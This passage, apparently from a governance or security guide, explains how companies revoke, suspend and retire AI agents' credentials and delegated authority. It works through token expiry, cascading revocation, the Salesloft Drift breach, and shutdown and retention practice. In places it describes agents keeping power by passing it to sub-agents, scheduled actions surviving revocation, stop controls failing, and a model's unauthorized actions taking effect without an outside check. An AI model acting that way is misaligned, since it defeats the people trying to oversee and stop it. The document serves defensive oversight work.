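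Suppose an administrator sets the invoice agent's cutoff to 2:00. At 2:10 the agent presents the token it received at 1:40. The signature is correct and the token has not expired, but the finance system refuses it because 1:40 is before the cutoff. This single stored time applies to every copy of the agent. If no token lasts longer than 60 minutes, the company can discard the cutoff after 3:00, because every token issued before 2:00 will have expired by then.

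Before setting the cutoff, the administrator has to stop the issuer from giving the agent new tokens. If the refresh token still works, the agent can get a new token at 2:01, after the cutoff, and services will accept it. Every service that checks tokens itself also has to receive the cutoff quickly.

### Pushed signals

When Lodderstedt and colleagues wrote in 2013, issuers had no standard way to notify services of a revocation. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online login, approved one called the Shared Signals Framework. It delivers security events between systems in real time (OpenID Foundation, 2025). Two companion standards define the events. CAEP covers changes to login sessions, and RISC covers changes to account security.

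The sending and receiving systems first agree on which events to share (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!*). When an administrator disables the invoice agent, the identity service can then notify the finance system. The finance system ends the agent's session without waiting for the token to expire, and it doesn't have to check with the issuer on every call.

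A pushed signal works only if the receiving system can tell which of its accounts the message is about and acts on it. Messages can also arrive late or get lost, so companies still need tokens that expire. Adoption is growing. In *Why CAEP matters now*, Tulshibagwale (2025) names Google, Apple, IBM, Okta, SailPoint and SGNL, where he is chief technology officer, among the adopters. Companies first tested their products together against the final standards in October 2025, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025).

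A more detailed profile, meant to help products from different companies work together, is not final. The working group agreed in September 2026 to revise it in response to reviewers' comments and then restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026). For now, a company should check whether each of its services acts on these signals before relying on them.

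### Adding up the delay

The time between an agent's first improper action and its last successful call is a sum:

delay = time to detect + time to act + propagation + leftover access

Propagation is the time a revocation takes to reach every server that issues or checks tokens. If a service checks self-contained tokens itself, leftover access lasts until the agent's last token expires; if it asks the issuer and stores the answers, leftover access lasts until the last stored answer expires.

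An agent that makes two calls a second with a 60-minute token can make 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 more calls if the issuer stops renewing its tokens just after giving it a new one. If the issuer stops at a random point in the token's life, the agent can make 3,600 more calls on average. With a five-minute token, the figures are 600 and 300.

The price is more requests to the issuer. If 10,000 agents each renew a token once an hour, the issuer handles about 3 renewals a second (10,000 ÷ 3,600). With five-minute tokens it handles about 33. The table adds two designs in which the service asks the issuer, assuming that each agent uses only one service:

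| Design | Most extra calls per agent | Average extra calls | Requests to the issuer per second, for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked by the service | 7,200 | 3,600 | About 3 |
| 5-minute token, checked by the service | 600 | 300 | About 33 |
| 60-minute token, issuer's answer kept for one minute | 120 | 60 | About 170 |
| 60-minute token, issuer asked about every call | None | None | About 20,000 |

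Shortening token lifetimes from 60 minutes to 5 cuts the calls an agent can still make after revocation by more than 90%. It adds about 30 requests a second, a modest load for a login service. Checking every call with the login service adds several hundred times as many requests, so it makes most sense for the few services where a single wrong call does serious harm.

Shortening token lifetimes helps less when detection is slow. Suppose a clerk notices the invoice agent's first wrong approval after two hours, an administrator takes 30 minutes to disable the agent, and the change takes one minute to spread. A 60-minute token has 30 minutes left on average, so the average delay is 120 + 30 + 1 + 30 = 181 minutes. With five-minute tokens it is 153.5 minutes, only 15% less. If an alarm catches the problem in one minute and disables the agent automatically, the averages are 32 and 4.5 minutes,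 so the shorter lifetime removes most of the delay.

A registry can shorten the time to act because an administrator can find the agent's credentials and sponsor in its entry and start at once. Without an entry, the administrator may spend most of the 30 minutes working out what to disable.

### The invoice agent's five credentials

The company has to end each of the invoice agent's credentials in a different place:

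| Credential | How to end it | What may keep working | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox token | Withdraw the employee's approval and revoke the refresh token | The current access token, until it expires | Nobody |
| Finance account | Disable the account | Tokens and sessions it already has | Nobody |
| Supplier database key | Cancel the key | Nothing, once the database refuses it | The other automation |
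| Model provider key | Cancel the key | The agent's other credentials | Nobody |
| Employee's permission to approve invoices | Withdraw it from the agent | Tokens already issued on her behalf | The employee, if someone disables her account by mistake |

The employee's permission becomes harder to withdraw if the agent has passed it to its sub-agents, but for an agent working alone, the shared key is the hardest of the five to withdraw.

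The supplier database identifies the key but not the program using it, so there is no separate identity to disable. Surapani and colleagues describe the revocation of such keys as "manual, irregular". The key has no built-in expiry, so the leftover access continues until someone cancels it. That person has good reason to hesitate, because canceling the key also stops the other automation that uses it.

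The company can avoid that interruption by rotating the key in steps. An administrator creates a second key, installs it in the other automation, confirms that the automation works and then cancels the first key. Until the first key is canceled, the invoice agent and anyone who copied its key can still use the database. If the changeover took two days, an agent making two calls a second could make 345,600 more calls, compared with 7,200 during the life of a 60-minute token. Some services allow only one key at a time, so replacing it still causes an interruption.

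If someone may have stolen the key, the company should cancel it at once and accept the interruption, because it will know what it broke and can repair it, but may never learn everything a thief did during two more days. If the company is only retiring the invoice agent, the slower route is reasonable. After the other automation has its new key and the agent has stopped, any further use of the old key points to a third program or a thief.

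If the invoice agent had a key of its own, the company would not face this choice.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It is made by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many customers used OAuth to connect Drift to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Drift held the access tokens for all of these customers, so a thief who broke into Salesloft could get into the records of hundreds of companies.

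The break-in began in March 2025, according to notices collected in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that Salesloft hired, found that from March to June the attacker had used the GitHub account where Salesloft stored its code. The attacker copied code, added a guest user and searched for secrets, then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens for customers' connections.

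From August 8 to at least August 18, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) conclude in Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the main aim was to find more credentials. The attacker searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The Hacker News (2025) later reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected.

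One of them was Cloudflare, which had already had to clean up after the Okta break-in two years earlier. According to its timeline (Cloudflare, 2025), the attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 at 22:14 UTC and spent parts of the next four days studying the data. On August 17 the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide it. Cloudflare saw no activity from the attacker after that day.

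On August 20 Salesloft detected the problem and, with Salesforce, revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) confirms that this ended the attacker's access to Salesforce through the app. The revocation came three days too late to stop the theft of Cloudflare's data. Cloudflare did not know at the time that the revocation concerned it, and learned of the theft only when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on August 23.

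Almost all of the delay came before Salesloft noticed the attacker, who had been using the tokens for 12 days. Salesloft acted the same day. Shorter-lived access tokens would not have changed much, because the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens and could presumably have renewed the access. Restricting where the tokens worked might have helped more. Salesloft told customers that Drift's traffic should come only from a published list of network addresses and to treat any other connection as suspect. A customer that had already enforced such a list could have blocked the first call made with a stolen token from any other address, though the attacker might still have found a way to send requests through Drift's own systems.

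Revoking the tokens also left it unclear whether the system they were stolen from was secure. On August 20 Salesloft asked customers to log in again and reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which gave Drift new tokens to store. Mandiant later dated the end of the intrusion to September 5, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. Salesloft reported at the time that it saw no sign of continuing attacks, and the published accounts do not show that the attacker used the new tokens. But a company should secure the system that held stolen credentials before storing new ones there.

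On August 28 Google reported that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on August 9 to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. At 04:09 UTC that day, according to its *Security Advisory* (2025), Salesforce disabled Drift's connection to Salesforce altogether. Hours later it disabled its connections to all other Salesloft products, although investigators had found no malicious activity there. Because of the Drift theft, customers of Salesloft's main product couldn't synchronize their records for ten days, until Salesforce restored those connections on September 7. It kept Drift disabled.

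Salesloft could replace the keys it managed for Drift's OAuth connections, and reported that this invalidated all the affected tokens. It could not cancel API keys that customers had created in other services. Customers who had connected Drift with those keys had to find each connection, log in to the service, cancel the old key and, when ready, give Drift a new one. Customers with an accurate record of Drift's connections could start cancelling keys right away.

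Ending Drift's access also did not revoke the credentials in the stolen data. Cloudflare searched its stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers may have pasted in while asking for help. It found no suspicious use of the tokens but replaced them all.

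## Revoking authority that an agent has passed on

When the company withdraws the invoice agent's permission to approve invoices, its sub-agents may still hold permissions it gave them. If those permissions survive, an agent can preserve its power by passing it to another agent before being cut off. If they always end too, one administrator can stop agents that other people also authorized. Database designers faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they began letting users share tables without going through a central administrator.

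### The rule from databases

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) sets out a rule for revoking access in System R, an experimental IBM database. The creator of a table could grant others access to it and also let them pass that access on. After a revocation, the permissions should be the same as if the revoked grant had never been made.

Suppose A and D both have access to a table and may pass it on:

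- At time 1, A grants access to B, who may also pass it on.
- At time 2, B grants access to C.
- At time 3, D grants access to B.

A then revokes its grant to B. Without that grant, B would have had no access to pass to C at time 2, so C loses access. B keeps access because D's grant to B at time 3 would still have succeeded.

The database stores the time of every grant, so it can work this out without replaying the history. It finds the earliest grant that B still has, which is D's at time 3, and cancels every grant B made before then. It then does the same for each person who lost a grant, and so on down the chain. This also removes circular grants. If C, not D, had granted access to B at time 3, B would seem to have a second source, but C's access came from B. The rule would cancel B's grant to C and then C's grant to B.

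In 1978, Ronald Fagin corrected a flaw in the original method. If someone made the same grant twice, System R kept only the earlier time. Suppose B grants C access at time 2, relying on a grant from A, and does so again at time 4, after D has also granted B access. When A revokes its grant, System R has a record of only the time 2 grant and cancels it, so C loses access that B had validly given. Fagin's version keeps both grants, and he proved it correct.

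### When onward grants should survive

Cascading revocation can be very disruptive. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) gives the example of an employee who is promoted and no longer needs some old permissions. A cascade would also remove the permissions she had granted to colleagues, and someone would have to grant them again. The paper proposes a non-cascading option, which rewrites her grants as if the person revoking her access had made them.

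In the example, C would then keep access, with A recorded as the grantor, even though A may never have heard of C. Bertino and colleagues suggest telling the revoker which grants will appear under their name, or logging who originally made them.

The reason for revoking an agent's authority should decide whether the grants it made to others are also revoked. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, would keep an employee's onward grants if she is changing jobs and delete them if she has abused her rights. Similarly, revocation should cascade when an agent is compromised, since a thief may have used it to set up other agents. In a routine handover, it may be better to keep the grants, provided that the new grantor reviews them.

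SQL, the standard database language, allows a third approach. According to Harvey Mudd College's course slides, a revocation with the RESTRICT option fails if the person losing the permission has passed it on. The administrator must then deal with the dependent permissions first, which suits a planned retirement but would be dangerous in an emergency.

The same slides test whether a permission survives by looking for any remaining path from the table's owner, without comparing times. This gives C a different result:

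| Rule applied when A revokes B's access | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel B's access and everything below it | Loses access | Loses access |
| Compare the times of the grants | Keeps access from D | Loses access |
| Look for any remaining path | Keeps access from D | Keeps access, now through D and B |
| Do not cascade | Keeps access from D | Keeps access, now from A |

For agents, there is a good case against letting C keep its access through D. D may have authorized B for an unrelated task and know nothing about C. If B still needs C's help, software can quickly make a new grant, which will go through the usual checks and show that the authority came from D.

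Comparing times doesn't fully solve this. If D's grant to B had come before B's grant to C, C would keep access after A revoked, even if B had enlisted C only for A's work. Griffiths and Wade noticed this problem and proposed labeled grants. B marks its grant to C with the label of A's grant, and C's grant ends when A revokes, even if B holds other grants. For agents, the label could be the task.

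### Chains of agents

OAuth tokens that name both the employee and the agent acting for her already carry some of the information such a rule needs. But finding everything that depends on one grant requires a record of the whole delegation chain, and chains can branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues point out.

Revocation is simplest when agents form a tree, with one parent each. In the production system described in *xChk* (2026), deleting a parent agent revokes all of its descendants and their API keys. No agent can have broader permissions than its parent. The revoked agents can't restore one another, because recovery requires a separately verified starting point, such as another person.

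A tree is the wrong model when two agents share a helper. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the agents that should lose access after a grant is withdrawn:

agents to cut off = (agents reachable before) − (agents still reachable without that grant)

They tested this on 1,960 withdrawals in workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for making agents. Canceling everything below the withdrawn grant cut off the shared helper in all 320 cases where it had another valid source of authority. Cascades that stopped at one organization's boundary missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority crossed it. The workflows were designed for the test, so these counts don't show how often companies have either problem. The formula also ignores when grants were made, so it would let C keep access in the earlier example.

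A list of current permissions is not enough to apply any of these rules. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes two situations in which an agent has scheduled a data export, and its current access is the same in both. In the first, its authority comes only through its manager. In the second, the organization has also authorized it directly. If the organization revokes the manager's grant, the export should stop in the first situation but go ahead in the second.

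Choi and colleagues prove that, with N agents, at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) grant histories can match on who can currently pass authority to whom, yet require different decisions after some later revocation. For five agents, that is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 histories. The record needed to tell them apart is small. For one permission, their model needs about N² yes-or-no facts, one for each possible direct grant. A hundred agents would need 10,000 facts, or a little over a kilobyte, though a practical record would also need names, dates and expiry times.

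The same paper tested whether AI models could make these decisions. GPT-5.6 saw pairs of cases that required opposite answers. With the full history, it got both answers right in 30 of 32 pairs. With a short extract that was identical for both cases, it got both right in none of the pairs, though any model could only have guessed. In another test, a different model proposed eight unauthorized actions in each of two sets of runs. All eight took effect in the runs without an outside check, and none did when a separate program compared each proposal with the record. An agent's memory is therefore a poor place to keep the record of grants.

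Expiry limits the harm if the record is incomplete or a cascade misses something. In the paper's model, a grant has to expire no later than the grant it came from. If the permission the employee gave the invoice agent ends on Friday, the agent can't give a sub-agent permission that lasts until Monday.

### One blueprint in many companies

Administrators can already trigger a cascade in Microsoft's Entra. Many companies can use the same blueprint, a software vendor's template for its agents' identities. According to Datadog Security Labs, the blueprint creates the agents at each company and logs them in, so they depend on it for as long as they run.

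An administrator at the vendor can select "Disable in all tenants" (a tenant is one organization's part of Entra). Microsoft has added a warning that this can make related agents in other tenants fail or lose functionality, according to the change log *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. With 40 customers and Entra's limit of 250 agent identities for each, a vendor could stop up to 10,000 agents with one command.

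An administrator at a customer company can act more narrowly by disabling one agent identity or the local copy of the blueprint, which stops only that company's agents. Microsoft's admin center lists the agent identities linked to a blueprint, so the administrator can check them first. A vendor would need to know which customers use its blueprint before it could warn them.

The right choice depends on where the fault is. If someone has stolen the blueprint's own credentials, the vendor should disable the blueprint everywhere, because the thief could log in as its agents at all 40 customers, and any customer left to act alone would be exposed until it did. If one customer has given its agent bad instructions, there is no reason to disable the other 39 customers' agents.

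Often nobody knows yet where the fault is, and cutting off everything can interrupt healthy services, as it did for Salesloft's customers. But disabling everything first is usually right for agents that can move money, because the vendor can reverse the shutdown. For agents that only draft text, a vendor can reasonably investigate first. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes an agent's maximum authority from what it may do at the moment. A system that used this distinction could let the invoice agents keep reading mail but block their approvals until the vendor found the fault.

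In an emergency, disabling a blueprint is better than deleting it. According to Microsoft, deletion also removes all the agent identities created from the blueprint and any user accounts those agents have.

A company that only suspends an agent also has to decide what happens to the agents below it. In the model by Bertino and colleagues, a suspended user can't use a permission, but the people she gave it to still can unless someone suspends them too. If the company applied that rule to the invoice agent, its sub-agents could keep working while it was suspended.

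### A sub-agent whose parent has ended

Suppose the invoice agent crashes after starting a sub-agent that reads attachments. It can't report its own failure, so another system has to detect the crash. Under *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a server marks an agent unreachable after 2.5 of its declared heartbeat intervals pass without a signal. With a one-minute interval, that takes two and a half minutes.

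Marking the parent unreachable doesn't stop the sub-agent unless the sub-agent's credentials depend on the parent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme in which the sub-agent's credential works only while the parent keeps proving that it is running. This limits how long the sub-agent can continue after the parent stops.

Work that the sub-agent has already handed to another service is harder to stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, tested actions that an agent had scheduled before someone shut it down. Neither canceling the task nor revoking the authority at its source stopped the actions. They stopped only when the service carrying them out also refused anything that relied on the revoked authority.

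System R checked a permission once per transaction, and a revocation had no effect until the transaction ended. This is reasonable for a database command that takes a second, but an agent's task can last for days, so services should check again before each payment or deletion.

For most sub-agents, the safest default is to end when the parent does, even if the parent crashes. The sub-agent reading attachments would lose a few minutes of work, and the company could run the batch again. If a sub-agent has to outlive its parent, someone should give it its own authority, with an expiry date, before the parent ends.

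### Authority from two people

Suppose two employees have each allowed the invoice agent to approve invoices, and one withdraws her permission. If either permission is enough, the agent should keep working for the other employee, because shutting it down would cancel an authorization that employee still wants.

However, the agent can't automatically continue with everything in its queue. Some invoices may be there because the first employee had permission to approve suppliers that the second can't. Zhu and Wang require the system to check that the remaining person's authority is sufficient by itself, then explicitly move any continuing work to that authority. Work that fails the check should stop. Otherwise the agent would go on using the withdrawn permission under the second employee's name.

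If the company requires both employees to approve large payments, the agent loses its power to make them when either employee withdraws permission. The formula in *VERA* doesn't cover this case because it assumes that any one source of authority is enough. The record therefore has to show whether the agent needs both permissions or only one.

Revocation can also fail when both employees withdraw their grants at the same moment. If the system processes each withdrawal separately against the same record, the other employee's grant still appears valid each time, so the system cuts off nothing. In randomly generated networks, Liu and colleagues found that processing withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the groups of withdrawals they tried. The system has to remove both grants first and then check what remains.

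### An employee who leaves

When the accounts payable employee resigns, the invoice agent can keep its own finance account under a new sponsor, because the account belongs to the company. The agent's permission to approve invoices on her behalf should end on her last day, even if she leaves on good terms. Otherwise the log will list a former employee as approving payments.

When an employee leaves, her manager should not automatically inherit the permission she granted. Under the non-cascading rule, the system would record the manager as having granted an approval power that the manager may never have examined. A successor should check what the permission allows and then grant a new one, ideally before she leaves.

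The successor's permission then corresponds to D's grant in the database example. The invoice agent can still approve invoices, but any sub-agent that got its permission earlier loses that permission. This hardly matters for the usual sub-agents, because the invoice agent starts new ones for each batch of mail. A sub-agent that runs for weeks would need a new grant, and the handover is a good time to ask whether it still needs the permission.

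If the company dismisses the employee for approving false invoices, it should go further and cancel every permission she gave to any agent, including those that don't use her name. It also has to review the payments, because Griffiths and Wade's rule resets permissions as if she had never granted them but doesn't recover money already paid.

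## Decommissioning an agent step by step

Decommissioning is the planned and verified retirement of an agent. Revoking its permissions only limits what it can do next, so decommissioning also includes finishing its half-done work, warning the people who rely on it and preserving the reasons for its past decisions.

Only about a fifth of the organizations the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed had a formal process for decommissioning agents. At the others, someone may just delete the agent from the platform where it ran. Nobody has to approve the deletion, keys issued by other services keep working, and the company has no evidence that the agent lost its access.

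Programmers call something "first-class" when a system handles it in its own right. Decommissioning is first-class if it is a state in the registry, with a person who has the authority to order it, fixed steps, evidence that the steps worked and a lasting record. Sprinto, the compliance-software company behind the opinion piece in Help Net Security, builds this into its product by disabling the delete button for registered AI systems. Retiring one means going through an offboarding stage that can require the owner's approval and a decision about the system's data.

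The record is useful even when nothing has gone wrong. SC Media's *Retiring an endpoint*, which is about laptops and servers, points out that a device that has stopped reporting may have been retired, broken down or been silenced by an attacker. All three look the same on a management console. When an AI agent's heartbeat stops, the reason is just as unclear unless the registry shows who retired it, when and why.

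### Why OWASP ranks improper offboarding first

Improper offboarding, the failure to disable or remove accounts and keys that nobody needs anymore, is the top entry in OWASP's 2025 list of risks from non-human identities. *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (GitHub, April 2025), a revision to that entry, distinguishes three ways it happens. A service shuts down but its account stays active, an owner leaves without a successor, or someone who has seen a credential leaves and nobody replaces the credential. The last is easy to overlook because the agent's owner and sponsor may both still be in place. For example, the developer who installed the invoice agent's supplier key might join a competitor and still know the key.

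*Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (Skverer, 2025) describes how contributors from five security companies rated risks using breach data, industry reports and their own experience. They rated each risk from 1 to 3 on how easily an attacker can exploit it, how common it is, how hard it is to detect and how much technical damage it can do. Improper offboarding got the highest rating on all four.

OWASP's *ランキング基準*, a Japanese translation of the ranking criteria, gives the assumptions behind these ratings. The contributors rated the worst possible damage if an organization already had the weakness and the attacker knew enough to use it. They left out the likelihood of an attack. The ranking is therefore a good reason to look for leftover credentials, but it doesn't show how often they lead to a breach.

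Evidence that a formal process reduces harm is weaker. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) simulates healthcare organizations that use a framework tying decommissioning to credential revocation and audit logs. The framework did much better on revocation than a lighter one, but the researchers assumed all the event probabilities and detection rates. About 80% of the benefit disappeared when the simulated organizations stalled in adopting the framework.

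### Four states

The four states that Surapani and colleagues propose can work like this:

| State | What exists | Can the agent act? | Where it can go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | A registry entry with an owner, purpose and permitted tools | No, it has no working credentials | Active or retired |
| Active | The entry and working credentials | Yes | Suspended |
| Suspended | The entry and the saved configuration | No | Active or retired |
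| Retired | The entry and the archived records | No | Nowhere |

Surapani and colleagues use these states to keep revocation separate from deletion. A company usually wants to revoke an agent's access quickly but delete the agent late, if at all, because deletion limits what the company can find out about the agent's past. If one button does both, an administrator who cuts off access in a hurry also destroys evidence, and one who wants to keep the evidence has to leave the access open.

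*L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, also separates retiring an agent from deleting its data. Retiring an agent removes its authority and its ability to run, and a later step called "collecting" deletes its inbox and memory. If the agent has sub-agents, the software retires the lowest ones first, so none is left running without a parent.

None of the four states describes an agent that still works but is due to be retired. The Amazon trial covers this case with a "deprecated" state, in which other agents can still find the agent but get a warning. According to *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, the agent becomes retired only after its grace period has ended, its users have moved elsewhere and its traffic has stopped. A company that uses the four states could get much the same effect by adding a retirement date to the agent's active entry.

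### The order of a planned retirement

*Decommissioning assets*, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's general guidance from May 2025 on retiring hardware, software and data, advises organizations to consider decommissioning when they first buy something. Before decommissioning an asset, they should prepare a way to undo the change and, where possible, test it. They should also have the replacement working before they do anything irreversible. Afterward, they should verify the result, keep evidence, update the inventory and watch for unexpected effects.

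For an agent, this gives six steps:

1. Announce the date to everyone who uses the agent or its results.
2. Move them to the replacement and check that it works.
3. Stop giving the agent new work and let it finish what it has.
4. Revoke its credentials.
5. Test that its old access fails.
6. Archive its records and mark it as retired.

The agent has to keep running during the first three steps, because revoking its credentials earlier would leave invoices half processed. Archiving comes last because a registry may be wrong if it lists an agent as retired before anyone has tested its access.

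### Retiring the invoice agent

Suppose the new finance system is ready to match invoices, and the invoice agent's sponsor announces on Monday, March 1, 2027, that the agent will stop on Friday, April 2. *Agent Decommissioning*, a community playbook for financial firms, recommends two weeks' notice for agents that a manager can retire and at least 30 days for those that need a governance committee's approval. People can retire their own minor agents without asking anyone. The invoice agent approves payments, so 30 days is reasonable.

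The notice goes to the people who read the Monday payment report, the employee whose approval permission the agent uses, and the team whose automation uses the same supplier key. That team then has a month to install a new key. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology-services company Concentrix recommends auditing the agent's last 60 days to find other users. This would catch a weekly report but could miss a quarterly one.

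On March 22 and 29, both systems produce the payment report, and a clerk compares the two versions. If the versions differ, the company postpones the retirement.

On March 31 the company redirects the invoice mailbox to the new system. Otherwise the agent might never run out of work, because suppliers would keep writing to the old address. The agent is now "draining", the term in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* for finishing current work while accepting no more. Under that protocol the agent itself reports when it is idle, so the company should check by counting the invoices. If 400 arrived in March, and the agent approved 391 while a clerk took over the 9 that matched no order, all 400 are accounted for. Payments the agent has already sent to the bank are harder to undo than drafts, so the clerk lists them so that nobody makes them twice.

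On Friday evening an administrator revokes all five of the agent's credentials, including the old supplier key, which the other automation no longer needs. A tester then tries each credential outside the agent, using a harmless request that succeeded that afternoon. Without that earlier success, an error might only mean that the tester mistyped the address. The tester destroys the test copies of the credentials afterward.

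Zhu and Wang allow three outcomes for a test: the old authority can no longer cause anything, it still can, or there isn't enough evidence to tell. They never treat a timeout as success, so if the model provider is down on Friday evening, the tester should record the result for that key as unknown and try again on Saturday. Their tests also showed that scheduled work can outlast a revocation, so the administrator has to check the invoice agent's queues as well as its credentials.

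The agent stays suspended until two more payment reports come out, in case somebody still needs it. If the company has to restore the agent, it should issue new credentials to the saved configuration, because the old ones may have been copied. Any login attempt during this time needs an explanation. Shane Barney of the password-management company Keeper Security gives the same advice about former employees in IT Brew's *What to remember when offboarding an employee*, and regards a successful attempt as especially serious.

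According to an opinion piece in Help Net Security, the retirement record should contain the time the company disabled the agent's identity and the time anything last acted under it. If the second time is more than about an hour after the first, the agent is still working. Activity within that hour could come from a token that hadn't expired.

### Emergency shutdown

When the invoice agent goes rogue, the order changes:

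1. Cut off its access from outside the agent.
2. Preserve its logs, its memory and the running program.
3. Tell the security team, the compliance officer and the sponsor.
4. Stop the work it left behind and undo what can be undone.
5. Provide the service some other way.
6. Decide whether to repair the agent or retire it.

Delay is more harmful with a rogue agent than with a healthy one. A healthy agent does no harm while the company prepares to retire it, so the main risk is interrupting its work. If a rogue agent approves three false invoices an hour, averaging $2,000 each, a one-day handover would cost $144,000, far more than preparing one payment report by hand.

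The access has to be cut from outside because an agent's own stop button may not work. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used open-source toolkits for building agents. The test programs used no AI model and logged when each action took effect. None of the six toolkits reliably stopped everything. Five could pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause. Some canceled runs also completed an action after reporting that they had stopped.

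Khan then ran real models on these toolkits, and an action slipped through in 215 of 1,200 runs. The gap rarely mattered on ordinary customer-service tasks because the models made their changes one at a time, but relying on that in an emergency is risky. A separate program that had to approve every action before it took effect blocked all the violations Khan had measured, provided that no action could bypass it.

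Cutting access first also protects evidence. An agent without credentials can do little damage, so the company can leave the program running long enough to copy its memory. Killing the program first could erase that memory, including any planted instruction that caused the trouble. If the agent can still do harm on the machine where it runs, for example by deleting files, the company should isolate the machine as well.

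*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) proposes recording a compensating action or a limited repair plan for each action that is too late to cancel. For the invoice agent, this could mean asking the bank to recall a payment. The playbook for financial firms allows one hour for disabling the agent, preserving evidence and informing the security and compliance chiefs. The incident report is due within a day, and the firm has a week to find the cause and decide whether to retire the agent permanently.

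Stopping an agent can be dangerous. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing agents through contracts, would narrow an agent's powers instead of revoking them when full termination would cause significant loss. The parties would agree on notice periods in advance. This is sensible for an agent that customers depend on around the clock, as long as someone has worked out beforehand which powers it can lose, since that would be hard to do well in the first hour of an incident.

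### Who may stop an agent and who may restart it

In Microsoft Entra, an owner, sponsor or administrator can disable an agent identity, but only an owner or administrator can enable it again. Microsoft's documentation used to list enabling among sponsors' powers. Microsoft now tells sponsors who disable an agent by mistake to contact an owner or administrator, according to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers*, which tracks changes to the documentation. Microsoft says managers, the people agents report to in Entra, can neither disable nor enable an agent identity.

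This asymmetry makes sense because wrongly stopping the invoice agent delays some payments, while wrongly restarting it could return the finance account to a thief. A sponsor can see that the agent's payments look wrong but usually can't tell whether someone has fixed the cause. Requiring a technical person for the restart also lets sponsors stop the agent quickly, because they don't have to decide when it is safe to restart.

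The rule has two weak points. Owners are optional in Entra, and if an agent has none, only an administrator can re-enable it. A sponsor who disables the invoice agent by mistake on a Sunday would then need to reach an administrator before the Monday report. If the agent does have an owner, a developer who is sure it is fine could re-enable it while the security team is still investigating. When a suspension follows an incident, a company should require a second person's approval before the agent is re-enabled.

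Sponsors can also delete an agent, but owners and administrators have 30 days to restore it. Companies should tell sponsors to disable agents instead, because there is no deadline for re-enabling them.

Restarting can also repeat work. In the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, Khan found that actions taken before a pause ran again when the program resumed. An invoice agent with this flaw could approve the same invoice twice. Before restarting it, the company should check which invoices were in progress and make sure the finance system refuses a second approval for the same invoice number.

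### What to keep and for how long

An opinion piece in Help Net Security describes a hypothetical agent that helped decide loan applications for 18 months before a better model replaced it. Two years later, an applicant's lawyer asks why the loan was denied. The company still has the decision, but explaining it requires the model and prompt versions in use at the time of the decision, the data the agent saw, the tools it called and the policy in force. The company has to save these details with each decision, because many of them will be gone by the time the agent is retired, and a copy of its final settings shows only what was in use at the end.

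*Auditable Agents* (2026) reduces an audit to five questions, and a missing answer can make a verdict impossible. For one of the invoice agent's approvals, the answers might be:

| Question | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| What happened? | The agent approved invoice 4471 for $3,200 |
| In what context? | The model and prompt versions, the order it found and the tools it called |
| Did it comply? | The matching rule in force that day |
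| Who was responsible? | The sponsor, and the employee whose permission it used |
| Can anyone trust the evidence? | A log that the agent could not edit |

Even if the company keeps all this, it may not be able to repeat the decision, because the provider may have withdrawn the model, and a model can give different answers to the same input. The record therefore has to be enough to explain the decision without a rerun.

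The retention period depends on the agent and the industry. The playbook for financial firms suggests at least 30 days for minor agents, one year for those a manager can retire and 7 to 10 years for the highest-risk ones. It lists US rules that require broker-dealers to keep records for six years, easily accessible for the first two, and public companies to keep them for seven. One year would have been too short for the rejected loan applicant. The period should run from each decision. If it ran from the agent's retirement, a company with a seven-year rule would keep the first decisions of an agent retired after five years for twelve years.

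Under the playbook, a company also keeps its highest-risk agents, disabled, for the whole period. This seems unnecessary if the company has archived the logs and settings, and someone could re-enable the agents' identities.

Long retention conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long companies may keep such data and often lets people have it erased, with exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. Practitioners also disagree about how much of a retired agent to keep. In IT Brew's article on retiring agents, Will Pocknell of the technology company Insight describes cleaning up until it is "almost as if the agent never existed", while Bourgault wants to archive the agent's prompts and reference material so it can be brought back.

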